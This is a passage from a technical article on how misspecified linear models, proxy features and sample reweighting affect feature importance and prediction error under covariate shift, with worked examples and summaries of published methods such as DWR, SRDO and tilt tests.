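The intrinsic importance of $x_1$ is 16. The model without $x_1$ has no misfit in training or deployment, because $1/3 + x_2$ remains the best prediction from $x_2$ alone. The full linear model has a misfit of 1 in training and 121 in deployment. The extrinsic importance of $x_1$ is therefore 16 + 0 − 1 = 15 in training and 16 + 0 − 121 = −105 in deployment. For $x_2$, the misfits cancel because the model fits the same poor line to $x_1^2$ with or without $x_2$. The intrinsic importance of $x_2$ is 15, so its extrinsic importance is 15 + 1 − 1 = 15 in training and 15 + 121 − 121 = 15 in deployment.

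Intrinsic and extrinsic importance can differ even without a shift. Zhao and Williamson simulated a yes-or-no outcome that depended equally on two of 60 features, each with an intrinsic importance of 0.071. Their extrinsic importance nearly matched the intrinsic value for a correctly specified logistic regression, but was about a fifth lower, at 0.057, for a misspecified linear model.

The corrected model predicts perfectly for negative values of $x_1$, although the training data contain none. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' result for correctly specified classes, which does not require bounded importance weights. Here the weights are infinite on half of the deployment range.

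However, the class has to be correct on the deployment range, and the analyst cannot establish that from training data. Suppose the analyst had added $x_1|x_1|$ instead of $x_1^2$. The two are identical on [0, 1], so the training error would again be 0. For negative $x_1$ they have opposite signs, and the kept fit would have a deployment error of 72. To prefer one term to the other, the analyst needs a reason from outside the data, such as knowledge of the physics or biology.

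### When a feature only varies less

As in the nitrogen example, a feature can also lose its usefulness when the model is correctly specified. Suppose the outcome is $y = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each has a variance of 1 in training. In deployment, the standard deviation of $x_1$ falls to 0.1, and everything else, including the averages, stays the same.

By Owen and Prieur's rule, each input to a linear function of independent inputs contributes its squared slope times its variance to the variance of the outcome. In training, $x_1$ contributes 1 out of 2, or 50%. In deployment it contributes 0.01 out of 1.01, or about 1%. The two features' shares were equal in training and are far apart in deployment, so this is a reversal too. But the fitted model, $x_1 + x_2$, is exactly right in both settings.

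The two kinds of reversal can look the same to an analyst who refits in deployment and compares how well each feature predicts alone. The kept fit tells them apart:

| | Misfit: $y = x_1^2 + x_2$ | Changed spread: $y = x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared of $x_1$ alone, training | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| R-squared of $x_1$ alone, deployment, refit | 0 | 0.01 |
| R-squared of $x_1$ alone, deployment, kept fit | −3.39 | 0.01 |
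| Coefficient on $x_1$, training and refit | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Effect of leaving $x_1$ out of the full kept model | error falls | error rises slightly |

A different feature or model is needed only when there is misfit. In the worked example, the analyst should either leave out $x_1$ or fit a curve to it instead of a straight line. When only the spread has changed, neither step would improve the predictions. $x_1$ would still account for about 1% of the variance, so leaving it out might be worthwhile if it is expensive to measure. That would be risky if the old conditions might return, because $x_1$ would then account for half of the variance again.

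A change in a feature's usefulness can matter even when the predictions are correct, because features can be expensive to measure. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) considers a manufacturer that must decide which sensors to build into a product before knowing where customers will use it. Each customer later fits a model that uses only some of the sensors, and the best selection can differ between environments.

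Both effects can occur at once and in opposite directions. In the worked example, the variance of $x_1$ rises from 15 to 60 units after the shift. If the straight line were the true relationship, $x_1$ would become four times as useful and account for 80% of the variance in the outcome. An analyst who trusted the line and knew only the new distribution of the inputs would therefore expect $x_1$ to become the more important feature, but using it would start to make the predictions worse.

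### What the example leaves out

Noise would add the same amount to every error in the tables, so the differences between models would not change. But it would pull the R-squared values towards zero and make the bend harder to notice. With a noise variance of 31 units, as large as the variance of the signal, the R-squared of $x_1$ alone would be 0.24 in training and −1.69 in deployment.

In a finite sample, the tie would not be exact. Buja and colleagues show that when the true relationship is nonlinear, the fitted slopes vary from sample to sample even without noise, because each sample contains different inputs. With 100 training cases, each slope in the worked example would have a standard error of about 0.03, by their formula for large samples. Which feature looked slightly better would then depend on chance. More data would shrink this variation, but the kept fit's deployment error would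 approach 121.

The supports overlap only in part because no training case has a negative $x_1$. Amortila and colleagues assume a finite upper limit on the importance weights, so their theory does not cover this example. The analyst also cannot correct the fit by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the missing ones, which would be possible if the training data included even a few negative values.

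Because the two features are independent, the curve in $x_1^2$ did not affect the coefficient of $x_2$, which was correct before and after the shift. If the features were correlated, the part of the curve that the line in $x_1$ misses could bias the coefficient of $x_2$.

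## How a wrong functional form gives weight to a proxy feature

A misspecified model can also fail after a shift because of a feature that has no effect on the outcome. A proxy feature predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with a feature that determines it. If the model cannot represent the determining feature's full effect, least squares gives weight to the proxy to approximate part of the remainder. This lowers the training error, but can raise the error after a shift that changes how the two features are correlated.

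### A proxy that ties with the feature it stands in for

A car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed. Let $s$ be the speed and $y = s^2$ the braking distance, in convenient units, with $s$ uniform on [0, 1]. Let $v$ be the gap that the driver leaves to the car ahead. On the open roads that supply the training data, drivers leave about as much room as they need to brake, so

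$$v = s^2 + e,$$

where the noise $e$ is independent of $s$, averages zero and has a variance of 1/180. The gap has no effect on the braking distance, and someone who knows the speed learns nothing more from the gap.

Variances and errors are again in units of 1/180. As with $x_1^2$ in the previous section, the outcome has a variance of 16. The best line in $s$, $s - 1/6$, has an error of 1, which gives an R-squared of 0.938. The proxy $v$ has a variance of 17, and its best line has a slope of 16/17 and an error of 16/17. Its R-squared is 0.941, slightly higher than that of $s$.

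Now fit both together. The line in $s$ misses the nonlinearity $\eta = s^2 - s + 1/6$, which has a variance of 1. The proxy contains the same curve plus noise, so the part of $v$ that no line in $s$ can explain is $\eta + e$, with a variance of 2. The weight on $v$ is the slope from regressing the first leftover on the second:

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\eta,\ \eta + e)}{\text{Var}(\eta + e)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

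The fitted model is $\hat{y} = -\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}v$. Adding $v$ halves the training error, from 1/180 to 1/360, even though $v$ gives no information about $y$ beyond what $s$ gives.

The analyst then uses the model in dense traffic, where the gap depends on how crowded the road is and not on speed. To isolate the effect, we assume that $s$ and $v$ each keep their training distribution but are now independent. This is covariate shift, because the joint distribution of the inputs has changed while the outcome given both inputs is still $s^2$. R-squared is in brackets.

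| Model | Training | Deployment, kept fit | Deployment, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ only | 1 (0.94) | 1 (0.94) | 1 (0.94) |
| $v$ only | 0.94 (0.94) | 31.1 (−0.94) | 16 (0) |
| Both | 0.5 (0.97) | 9 (0.44) | 1 (0.94) |

The error of the kept fit with both features is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - \tfrac{1}{6}) + \eta - \tfrac{1}{2}v$. In deployment these three terms are uncorrelated and their averages cancel, so the mean squared error is 15/4 + 1 + 17/4 = 9 units, or 1/20, which is nine times the error of the model with $s$ alone. The model with $s$ alone predicts better even if the gap becomes unrelated to speed in only some cases, provided they are more than one in 17.

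As with the hot dry field earlier, only the combinations of features are new, so checking each feature separately would not reveal the shift. The usual importance scores don't reveal the problem in training either. Dropping $v$ and refitting raises the error by 0.5, compared with 0.44 for $s$, and shuffling $v$ raises it by 8.5, compared with 7.5 for $s$. Shuffling $v$ in the training data produces exactly the deployment distribution of this example, so the 8.5 increase that makes $v$ look important is also how much the error rises when $v$ decouples from $s$.

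A more accurate proxy leads to a larger deployment error. If the noise in $v$ has a variance of $\tau$ units, the weight on $v$ is $1/(1+\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the full model's training error falls to 0.09 and its deployment error rises to 26.7. With $\tau = 10$, the training error is 0.91 and the deployment error is 1.34.

If the analyst adds $s^2$ as a feature, its coefficient is 1 and the coefficients on $s$ and $v$ are both zero. The model then has no error left for the proxy to reduce, so the shift does not make its predictions worse.

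### Where the weight comes from in general

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, derive the proxy's weight for linear models. They split the features into stable ones, $S$, which affect the outcome in the same way everywhere, and unstable ones, $V$, which have no effect on it but may be correlated with it. The outcome is $\beta_S S + g(S)$ plus noise, and the analyst leaves out the nonlinear part $g$. With one feature of each kind, both centred at zero, and unlimited data, the fitted coefficient on $V$ is

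$$\hat\beta_V = \frac{E[V g(S)] + E[VS](\beta_S - \hat\beta_S)}{E[V^2]}.$$

The correct value is zero. The first term arises because $V$ is correlated with the part of the outcome that the model leaves out, and the second because $V$ is correlated with $S$, whose coefficient is wrong.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they adjust for a confounder, a variable that affects both the exposure under study and the outcome. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists as a common error the belief that controlling for a covariate's linear effect is the same as controlling for the covariate. One of its examples is body mass index, since people in the middle of the range often have the best outcomes. A study that adjusts for body mass index with a straight line can attribute some of the index's effect to another variable. Schuster,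 Rijnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates*, note that researchers commonly check whether the exposure's effect is linear, but most do not check the confounder's.

Even a slight misspecification can distort the coefficients badly when features are strongly correlated. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true average outcome is a linear function plus a term that never exceeds $\delta$ in size, and shows that the coefficients can be off by as much as $\delta/\gamma$ even with unlimited data, where $\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. For two features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, $\gamma$ is 0.1, so the coefficients can be off by as much as $10\delta$. These errors can be hard to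 notice in training because they mostly cancel as long as the two features move together.

A related problem affects random forests. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome equal to $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise with a variance of 1. The two real features had a correlation of 0.5, and three irrelevant features each had a correlation of 0.8 with every other feature. With 1,000 observations, the forest's standard importance score ranked the irrelevant features above the real ones. Each irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, against 0.75 for each real feature, because it tracks both real features. A tree that splits on one feature at a time therefore tends to split on an irrelevant feature instead of a real one. A linear regression would be correctly specified here and, with enough data, would give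 the irrelevant features no weight.

### Dropping a feature can change the outcome rule

Corn yields given nitrogen alone differed between the cool and hot regions. In the same way, if the analyst records only the gap, the average braking distance at a given gap differs between open roads and dense traffic. That average is

$$E[y \mid v] = \int E[y \mid s, v]\, p(s \mid v)\, ds.$$

The first factor in the integral stays the same, but the second changes when the gap no longer varies with speed. The average braking distance increases with the gap in training, whereas in deployment it is 1/3 at every gap.

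*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives an identity that makes this precise. Let $t$ mark whether a case comes from training or deployment, and let $I$ be mutual information. Then

$$I(x, y;\, t) = I(x;\, t) + I(y;\, t \mid x).$$

The left side measures the total shift. The first term on the right is covariate shift and the second is concept shift, meaning a change in the outcome rule. In the braking example, the choice of features decides which of the two terms is positive:

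| Features in $x$ | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $v$ | yes | no |
| $s$ only | no | no |
| $v$ only | no | yes |

Feature selection can therefore turn a harmless shift into a harmful one. A selector that keeps only the best feature in training would choose $v$ over $s$, by 0.941 to 0.938, and so create concept shift, whereas choosing $s$ would leave the analyst with no shift at all.

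For yes-or-no outcomes, Tasche (2022) proves in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* when a reduced set of features is safe in this sense. A reduced set is called sufficient if the probability of a "yes" given that set equals the probability given all the features. It is sufficient if and only if covariate shift in the full set carries over to the reduced set for every deployment distribution that puts no probability where training has none.

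The "only if" part has a simple proof. The deployment population could be a subgroup of the training population, picked out by a feature the analyst dropped. Given all the features, the outcome rule in the subgroup is the same as before. If the dropped feature carried information that the others lack, some such subgroup would have a different outcome rule given the remaining features. Tasche adds that an insufficient set of features can still preserve covariate shift for particular deployment distributions.

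Coarsening a feature can make covariate shift fail, just as dropping one can. In one example, Tasche replaces a continuous score with a record of whether it exceeds a cut-off, and finds that covariate shift then fails for every cut-off. Label shift, by contrast, still holds after any such loss of information.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses real data to construct a case in which a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is applied to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Education affects employment, but the training features leave it out. The paper's method for breaking down the drop in performance attributes a substantial part to a change in how the recorded features relate to employment. The paper suggests looking for missing variables in such a case, because recording one more feature can often cost less than collecting enough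 Maryland data to fit a new model.

Models that learn their own features run the same risk. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) compress the inputs into a few learned features before correcting for the shift. They point out that this compression can lose predictive information, which can make the relationship between the learned features and the outcome differ between training and deployment. Their bound on deployment error includes a term for this mismatch.

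### Reweighting the data until the features are independent

If $V$ is independent of $S$, both terms in Kuang and colleagues' formula are zero, so the coefficient on $V$ is zero even though the model still leaves out $g$. An analyst can try to make $V$ independent of $S$ by giving more weight to training cases in which the features disagree, such as fast cars with small gaps. The weights depend only on the inputs, so they do not change the outcome rule. This method needs no deployment data, unlike density-ratio weighting, which weights training cases to match known deployment inputs.

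Shen and colleagues' version, SRDO (Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator), works as follows:

1. Make an artificial data set by drawing each feature separately at random from its own column. Each feature keeps its distribution, but the features are now independent.
2. Train a classifier to tell the artificial rows from the real ones.
3. Weight each real row by the classifier's probability that it is artificial, divided by the probability that it is real, and scale the weights to average 1.
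4. Fit the linear model by weighted least squares.

In the braking example, perfect weights would give $s$ a coefficient of 1 and $v$ a coefficient of 0. The training error would rise from 0.5 to 1 because the model would no longer rely on the proxy.

Kuang and colleagues' version, DWR (Decorrelated Weighting Regression), searches directly, without a classifier, for weights that make the covariance between each pair of features small. It alternates between updating the weights and updating the regression, and limits the size of the squared weights so that a few cases do not dominate.

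Zero covariance is weaker than independence, and it may not be enough. Suppose $s$ is uniform on [−1, 1] and $v$ is still $s^2 + e$. By symmetry, $s$ and $v$ are uncorrelated, so DWR's criterion would leave the sample weights equal. Yet the best linear fit gives $s$ a coefficient of zero and $v$ a coefficient of 16/17. Kuang and colleagues say that analysts can handle such cases by including powers of the features, but this adds conditions that the sample weights must satisfy.

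### The minimal stable variable set

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, interpret reweighting as a way of selecting features. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set $S$ of the recorded features for which

$$E[Y \mid S] = E[Y \mid X]$$

in training. In the braking example it contains only $s$. They assume that every combination of feature values has positive density in training, which guarantees that there is only one such set. If $v$ equalled $s^2$ exactly, the assumption would fail, and $s$ alone and $v$ alone would both qualify.

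They then prove that, given unlimited data, any weights that make all features independent with mean zero give a coefficient of exactly zero to every feature outside the minimal set. Under the same conditions, for each feature inside the set, some such weights give it a nonzero coefficient. Neither result requires the true relationship to be linear.

The first result holds because, with independent, centred features, the coefficient on $X_i$ is proportional to the weighted average of $X_i Y$. If $X_i$ lies outside the set, the average of $Y$ given all features depends only on $S$, which is independent of $X_i$ under the weights. The weighted average of $X_i Y$ is therefore zero, and so is the coefficient.

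The second result is weaker because it guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Xu, Zhang and colleagues say the method may miss a relevant feature "in very rare cases", when the feature is uncorrelated with the outcome under the weights actually used. These cases may be less rare than that, because any U-shaped effect can produce one if the inputs lie evenly on both sides of its lowest point, as $x_1$ did after the shift in the previous section's example.

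The set is also optimal only for certain learners. The proof that it contains everything needed for good predictions after any covariate shift assumes that deployment has the same support as training and that the final model can approximate any average outcome, which a linear model cannot do. The natural procedure is to choose features with the weighted linear fit and then train a flexible model on them, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments. An analyst who must keep the linear model can sometimes gain from a proxy, as the training column of the braking example shows.

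### How well reweighting works in experiments

Kuang and colleagues tested DWR on simulated data with ten features, five of them stable. The outcome was linear in the stable features plus the product of three of them, and the fitted model left out that product. They made one unstable feature correlate with the outcome by keeping cases in which it was close to the true average outcome given the inputs. This selection uses only the inputs, so it produces a covariate shift. They varied the strength of the correlation across the test sets and reversed its sign in some.

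With 2,000 training cases, the total error in the unstable features' coefficients was 0.332 for least squares and 0.077 for DWR. Compared with least squares, DWR also reduced the average prediction error across test sets from 0.514 to 0.473 and its standard deviation from 0.090 to 0.012. Lasso and ridge regression, which shrink coefficients to prevent overfitting, did slightly worse than least squares. DWR predicted less accurately than all three when the test correlation resembled the one in training, because the proxy was still useful there.

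DWR corrected the coefficients much less effectively when there were more features. With ten features and a somewhat weaker training correlation, it cut the error in the unstable coefficients by 79%, from 0.243 to 0.052. With 40 features and the same number of cases, it cut that error by only 8%, though the predictions still improved.

Shen and colleagues report similar gains for SRDO. With 1,000 cases and correlations of 0.9 within pairs of features, the average prediction error fell from 1.476 to 1.225. With 500 cases, SRDO brought no gain. The prediction errors were 1.382 and 1.385, and the coefficients were slightly worse than those of least squares. However, this simulation doesn't cleanly test covariate shift, because the outcome rule must have changed between training and test. The term used to represent misspecification is itself a linear combination of the features. If that combination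 had stayed fixed, least squares would have learned it, and with 10,000 training cases its error would have been close to the noise level of 1. The reported error was 1.574.

Real data show the same pattern of gains under large shifts and losses or ties under small ones:

- Kuang and colleagues predicted particulate air pollution from weather in ten US states, training on one. DWR did worse than the baselines in states with similar weather and better in states with very different weather. They tuned the methods on data from four of the states, so the other states were not all unknown.
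- Shen and colleagues predicted house prices in King County, Washington, from 16 features, training on houses built between 1900 and 1919. SRDO matched the other methods on houses from the first two of six building periods and clearly beat them on the last four.
- On reactions to advertisements in the messaging app WeChat, with training on users in their twenties, SRDO's improvement was moderate. Shen and colleagues suggest that the features were less correlated there.

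The outcome rule may have changed in all three cases. For example, buyers may value an extra bathroom differently in old and new houses. So these tests show that reweighting can help in practice, but they don't confirm the theory's explanation of why it helps.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 simulated cases and ranked ten features by their weighted coefficients. DWR and SRDO recovered the five relevant features better than eight other selection methods, including random forests and lasso. A neural network trained on the top five predicted best across the test sets. SRDO did better than DWR when the outcome was a complex nonlinear function. All methods got worse as the misleading correlation in the training data grew stronger.

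### Why the weights need so much data

Weighting makes some cases count for much more than others, which raises the variance of the fit. If the weights $w$ average 1, the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision, is roughly $n / E[w^2]$. Shen and colleagues bound the error of the weighted coefficients by a sum of two terms, of order

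$$\frac{\delta}{\tilde\gamma} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\sigma}{\tilde\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{E[w^2]}{n}},$$

where $\tilde\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue after weighting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Reweighting shrinks the first term by raising $\tilde\gamma$, but it usually enlarges the second through $E[w^2]$.

The second term can grow without limit. For two normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$, the weights that SRDO aims for satisfy

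$$E[w^2] = \frac{1 - \rho^2}{\sqrt{1 - 4\rho^2}}$$

when $\rho$ is below 0.5 in size. At 0.4 this is 1.4, so the analyst loses less than a third of the effective sample. At 0.5 and above, $E[w^2]$ is infinite. In the braking example with normal noise, the correlation between $s$ and $v$ is 0.94 and $E[w^2]$ exceeds $10^{70}$. The training distribution technically satisfies the positive-density condition, but no real data set would contain the cases that matter most, fast cars with almost no gap. If the noise had a small fixed limit, such cases could not occur at all, and no weights could make the features independent.

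In practice the classifier smooths out the most extreme weights, which keeps the variance finite but leaves some of the correlation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues' error bound for finite samples reflects both problems, with one part that shrinks as the sample grows and another that disappears only if the estimated weights approach the ideal ones.

*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) attributes much of the loss of effective sample size to trying to make all features independent of each other. If the stable features are strongly correlated with each other, removing those correlations reduces the effective sample size, and both DWR and SRDO then need enormous samples. The paper combines reweighting with a limit on the number of features in the model.

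*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair that needs less computation, which is to learn the weights ten times from different random starting points and average them. This is legitimate because many sets of weights satisfy the same conditions. With ten features and more than 56 cases, a strict version of DWR has either no solutions or infinitely many, and the average of several solutions is also a solution. The table gives average prediction errors from the paper's simulation with correlations of 0.9 among the stable features.

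| Method | 1,000 cases | 15,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.393 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.391 |
| DWR, averaged weights | 0.507 | 0.375 |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.428 |
| SRDO, averaged weights | 0.392 | 0.418 |
| Sparse variant | 0.376 | 0.409 |
| Sparse variant, averaged weights | 0.359 | 0.340 |

Averaging helps every method. With 1,000 cases, plain DWR is about 50% worse than no reweighting. Even with 15,000 cases, neither DWR nor SRDO beats least squares on average error, though both vary less from one test set to another. The best combination lowers the average error by 11% with 15,000 cases.

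Separating only one feature from the rest at a time also preserves effective sample size. Fröhlich and colleagues do this while training random forests and neural networks, with an adjustable minimum effective sample size. A low minimum separates real features from irrelevant ones more reliably, while a high minimum gives better predictions on data like the training data. They mainly want better importance scores, but in their simulations the reweighted forest also often predicted better after a shift. Jiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for weighting towards known deployment inputs, where a shift in a feature unrelated to the outcome adds variance to the weights without benefit.

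None of these methods can compensate for a determining feature missing from the data. Kuang and colleagues assume that all stable features are in the data. If the data include the gap but not the speed, the gap is the minimal stable variable set, so reweighting keeps it. The predictions then fail as soon as drivers stop leaving room in proportion to their braking distance.

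## Finding fragile features before deployment

A feature is fragile if it helps predictions in training but a shift in the inputs could make it useless or harmful. In the example with $y = x_1^2 + x_2$ and a linear model, $x_1$ is fragile and $x_2$ is not, yet drop-and-refit, shuffling and coefficient size all give the two features equal scores on the training data. The training data do contain evidence of the difference, because the best slope on $x_1$ varies across the training range. An analyst can detect this variation by refitting the model with different weights on the same cases.

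### What importance scores miss

More data would not break the tie. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that shuffling feature $j$ raises the mean squared error by an average of

$$2\hat\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j).$$

Both features in the example have a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 15 units (one unit is 1/180), so shuffling either one adds 30 units. The formula has no term for nonlinearity, so a feature with a curved effect gets the same score as one with a linear effect whenever their coefficients and variances match.

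When features are correlated, shuffling one of them also creates combinations of values that rarely or never occur. If a model uses both gender and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In more flexible models, the score then depends on what the model predicts where it had little or no training data.

Hooker and Mentch show how shuffling a feature to measure its importance can inflate its score. They trained random forests on 200 cases in which the outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The training data lie along the diagonal of a square, and shuffling $x_2$ spreads them over the whole square, including corners that were empty in training. In those corners, each tree predicts an average of cases from one end of the diagonal or the other, so the forest's prediction changes with $x_2$ and the irrelevant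 feature looks useful. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data made widely varying predictions in those corners, which also raised the importance scores.

In a larger simulation, the outcome was a linear function of ten features, and only the first two were correlated. Random forests and neural networks ranked those two above three others with the same coefficient, and often above a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the features correctly.

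Hooker and Mentch recommend four alternatives, three of which retrain the model:

- Drop the feature and refit.
- Shuffle the feature, then refit on the shuffled data.
- Replace the feature with random draws from its distribution given the other features, then refit.
- Make the same replacement but keep the original model.

The four methods gave similar rankings in simulations, but the choice between methods matters in practice. For a random forest predicting hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling, which doesn't retrain the model, but quite unimportant when the model was retrained after shuffling. A screening rule based on ordinary shuffling might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

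The alternatives also have a weakness, because they can give an important feature a low score when other features are correlated with it. For linear models, the drop-and-refit score is the feature's squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot explain linearly. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found in simulations that the score of a truly important feature shrank when a strongly correlated one was present. Hooker and Mentch suggest also removing correlated features in pairs, since their joint importance cannot be seen from the score of either one.

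Comparing shuffling scores with drop-and-refit scores does not identify a proxy either. In the braking example, the shuffling score is 17 times the drop-and-refit score for both the proxy $v$ and the speed $s$. With two features, this ratio depends only on the correlation between them, so it is the same for both.

### Importance belongs to a distribution

*LUCID* (2026) defines shuffling, conditional replacement and drop-and-refit as averages over the distribution that produced the data. *MCIR* (2026) proposes another score for correlated features and notes that a distribution shift can change the score's ranking of features. It also notes that bootstrap checks address sampling variability but do not guarantee robustness to such a shift.

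*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) gives an interval for a feature's importance that accounts for how importance scores can depend on the data distribution. A measure is called distribution-invariant if a fixed model gets the same value under every distribution. A linear model's coefficients are distribution-invariant, while shuffling scores are distribution-dependent. The interval is designed for cases where an unrecorded variable divides the population into groups with different inputs and different relationships between inputs and outcome. It starts as the range of importance across all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. It is then widened for sampling error and for "VI-drift", the most that a fixed model's score can differ between one group and the rest.

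The method was tested on data about reoffending, college dropout, loan repayment and wine quality, after the cases were relabelled so that each feature's true importance was known. The intervals consistently reached the target coverage of 80% only when they included all three allowances. But the experiments used the true drift, which an analyst would have to guess.

A measure of feature importance is not a better guide just because it stays the same when the inputs shift. In the worked example, the kept coefficient on $x_1$ is 1 before and after the shift, but the feature goes from lowering the error by 15 units to raising it by 105. In *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021) trained a second model to estimate the first one's loss. They report more accurate importance scores under shift than earlier methods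 produced, without retraining. These scores describe how a given model uses its features, whereas the tests below look for a wrong functional form.

### Refitting with weights that depend only on the inputs

An analyst can create an artificial covariate shift from the training data alone. Give each case a positive weight $w(x)$ that depends on its inputs and not on its outcome, and scale the weights to average 1. The density of the inputs becomes $w(x)p(x)$, but the outcome rule stays the same:

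$$p_w(y \mid x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(y, x)}{w(x)\,p(x)} = p(y \mid x).$$

If the true average outcome is linear in the features, weighting cannot change the best coefficients (part of Proposition 4.1). So if weighting moves a coefficient by more than chance would explain, that is evidence that the linear model is misspecified.

In 1980, the econometrician Halbert White proposed a test on this basis that compares weighted and unweighted coefficients. He recommended trying several weight functions but gave no system for choosing them. The lecture notes *Additional Topics on Linear Regression* stress that the test's power depends on this choice, and describe White's later suggestion to give more weight where the linear model fits poorly. To do this, the analyst regresses the squared errors on the features, their squares and their products, and uses the predicted values as weights.

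In the worked example, the choice of weights determines whether the slope on $x_1$ changes. The line fitted to $x_1^2$ has its largest errors at the two ends of [0, 1], and these errors are equal. White's later weights would therefore favour both ends equally, which would move the intercept but leave the slope on $x_1$ at exactly 1. Weights that favour one end do change this slope, which is 0.5 when the line is fitted to the lower half of the range and 1.5 when it is fitted to the upper half. The slope on $x_2$ is 1 throughout.

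In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja and colleagues turn one-sided weighting into a routine:

1. Choose a variable $Z$, which can be one of the features or a function of them, such as the model's prediction.
2. Take the nine deciles of $Z$, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, as centres.
3. For each centre $\xi$, weight every case in proportion to $\exp(-(z - \xi)^2 / 2\gamma^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the standard deviation of $Z$.
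4. Refit the model with these weights, and plot the coefficient of interest against $\xi$. The resulting curve is called a trace.
5. Draw bootstrap samples (random samples of the original cases, with replacement), repeat the steps on each, and record the difference between the last and first points of the trace. If zero lies far out in the distribution of these differences, the coefficient has probably changed.

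Buja and colleagues call the last step a tilt test. They compare only the ends of each trace because most traces they have seen rise or fall steadily.

In the worked example with unlimited data, weighting by $x_1$ makes the trace for its slope rise from 0.69 to 1.31. This rise is smaller than the one between the two halves because the weights are broad and each refit still uses cases from the whole range. Narrower weights would make the trace steeper but the estimates noisier, and with the standard width, the effective sample size at the outermost deciles is already only about 60% of the number of cases. The trace for $x_2$ is flat. Weighting by $x_2$ instead makes both traces flat, because the distribution of $x_1$ does not change. To find a feature's curvature, the analyst therefore has to weight by that feature or by something related to it.

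The tilt test can also miss a proxy that gets its weight from curvature. In the braking example, the coefficient on the gap $v$ is 0.5 over the full range of speeds. It falls to 0.06 when the analyst refits on only the slow cars or only the fast cars, because a straight line in speed fits almost well enough over half the range and leaves little for the gap to explain. The tilt is therefore zero, even though both values are far below the unweighted coefficient. The coefficient on speed does tilt, from 0.47 to 1.41, so the test still shows that the model is wrong. To see that the gap is the doubtful feature, the analyst must compare the whole trace with the unweighted estimate.

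### The homelessness data

Buja and colleagues apply the diagnostic to 505 census tracts in the Los Angeles area. The outcome is the number of homeless people on the streets of each tract. The six features are median household income, the percentage of minority residents, and the percentages of vacant, commercial, residential and industrial lots.

In the ordinary linear fit, the coefficient on the minority percentage is statistically insignificant, so an analyst who selected features by significance would probably discard it. Weighting the fit by the feature itself gives a slope that is negative and significant near 20%, and positive and weakly significant near 80%. The difference between the ends of the trace is 0.786, with a p-value of 0.01. As with $x_1$ on [−1, 1], a fall and a rise roughly cancel in the straight-line fit. The feature looks useless in these data but could be useful in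 a city where most tracts lie at one end of the range.

The same procedure can detect interactions if the analyst weights by one feature and tracks the coefficient of another. Buja and colleagues did this for the share of vacant lots, because a city could turn such lots into parks or playgrounds. The coefficient for vacant lots is positive, and it is larger in tracts with a high minority percentage (p = 0.01), low income (p = 0.03) or a high share of residential lots (p = 0.03). A single coefficient averages over these differences, so it would change if the model were refitted on a city with a different mix of tracts.

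Some caution about these p-values is warranted. Buja and colleagues used 199 bootstrap samples, so the smallest possible value is 0.01. They describe the reversal for the minority percentage as a finding "if real". They ran six tests that weighted a feature by itself. If all six slopes were constant and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would still be about 6%. However, five of the 18 plots they show have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one.

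A change in a feature's coefficient also doesn't prove that the feature will hurt predictions. The slope on $x_1$ changes in the same way whether the deployment inputs spread to [−1, 1], where including $x_1$ makes the predictions much worse, or shift to [1, 2], where including it still helps.

### Testing a whole set of shifts at once

Weighting by one variable at a time covers only simple shifts. Wen and colleagues consider many at once by treating the problem as a game. A learner chooses a model $\theta$, and an adversary then chooses weights to make that model's loss as large as possible:

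$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w \in W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, and $W$ is the set of weight functions the analyst allows. Each function in $W$ is a sum of simple pieces with limited sizes, scaled so that the weights average 1. The pieces can be bell-shaped bumps centred on data points, or they can represent groups such as men and women or age ranges. In practice, Wen and colleagues also add a penalty against overfitting.

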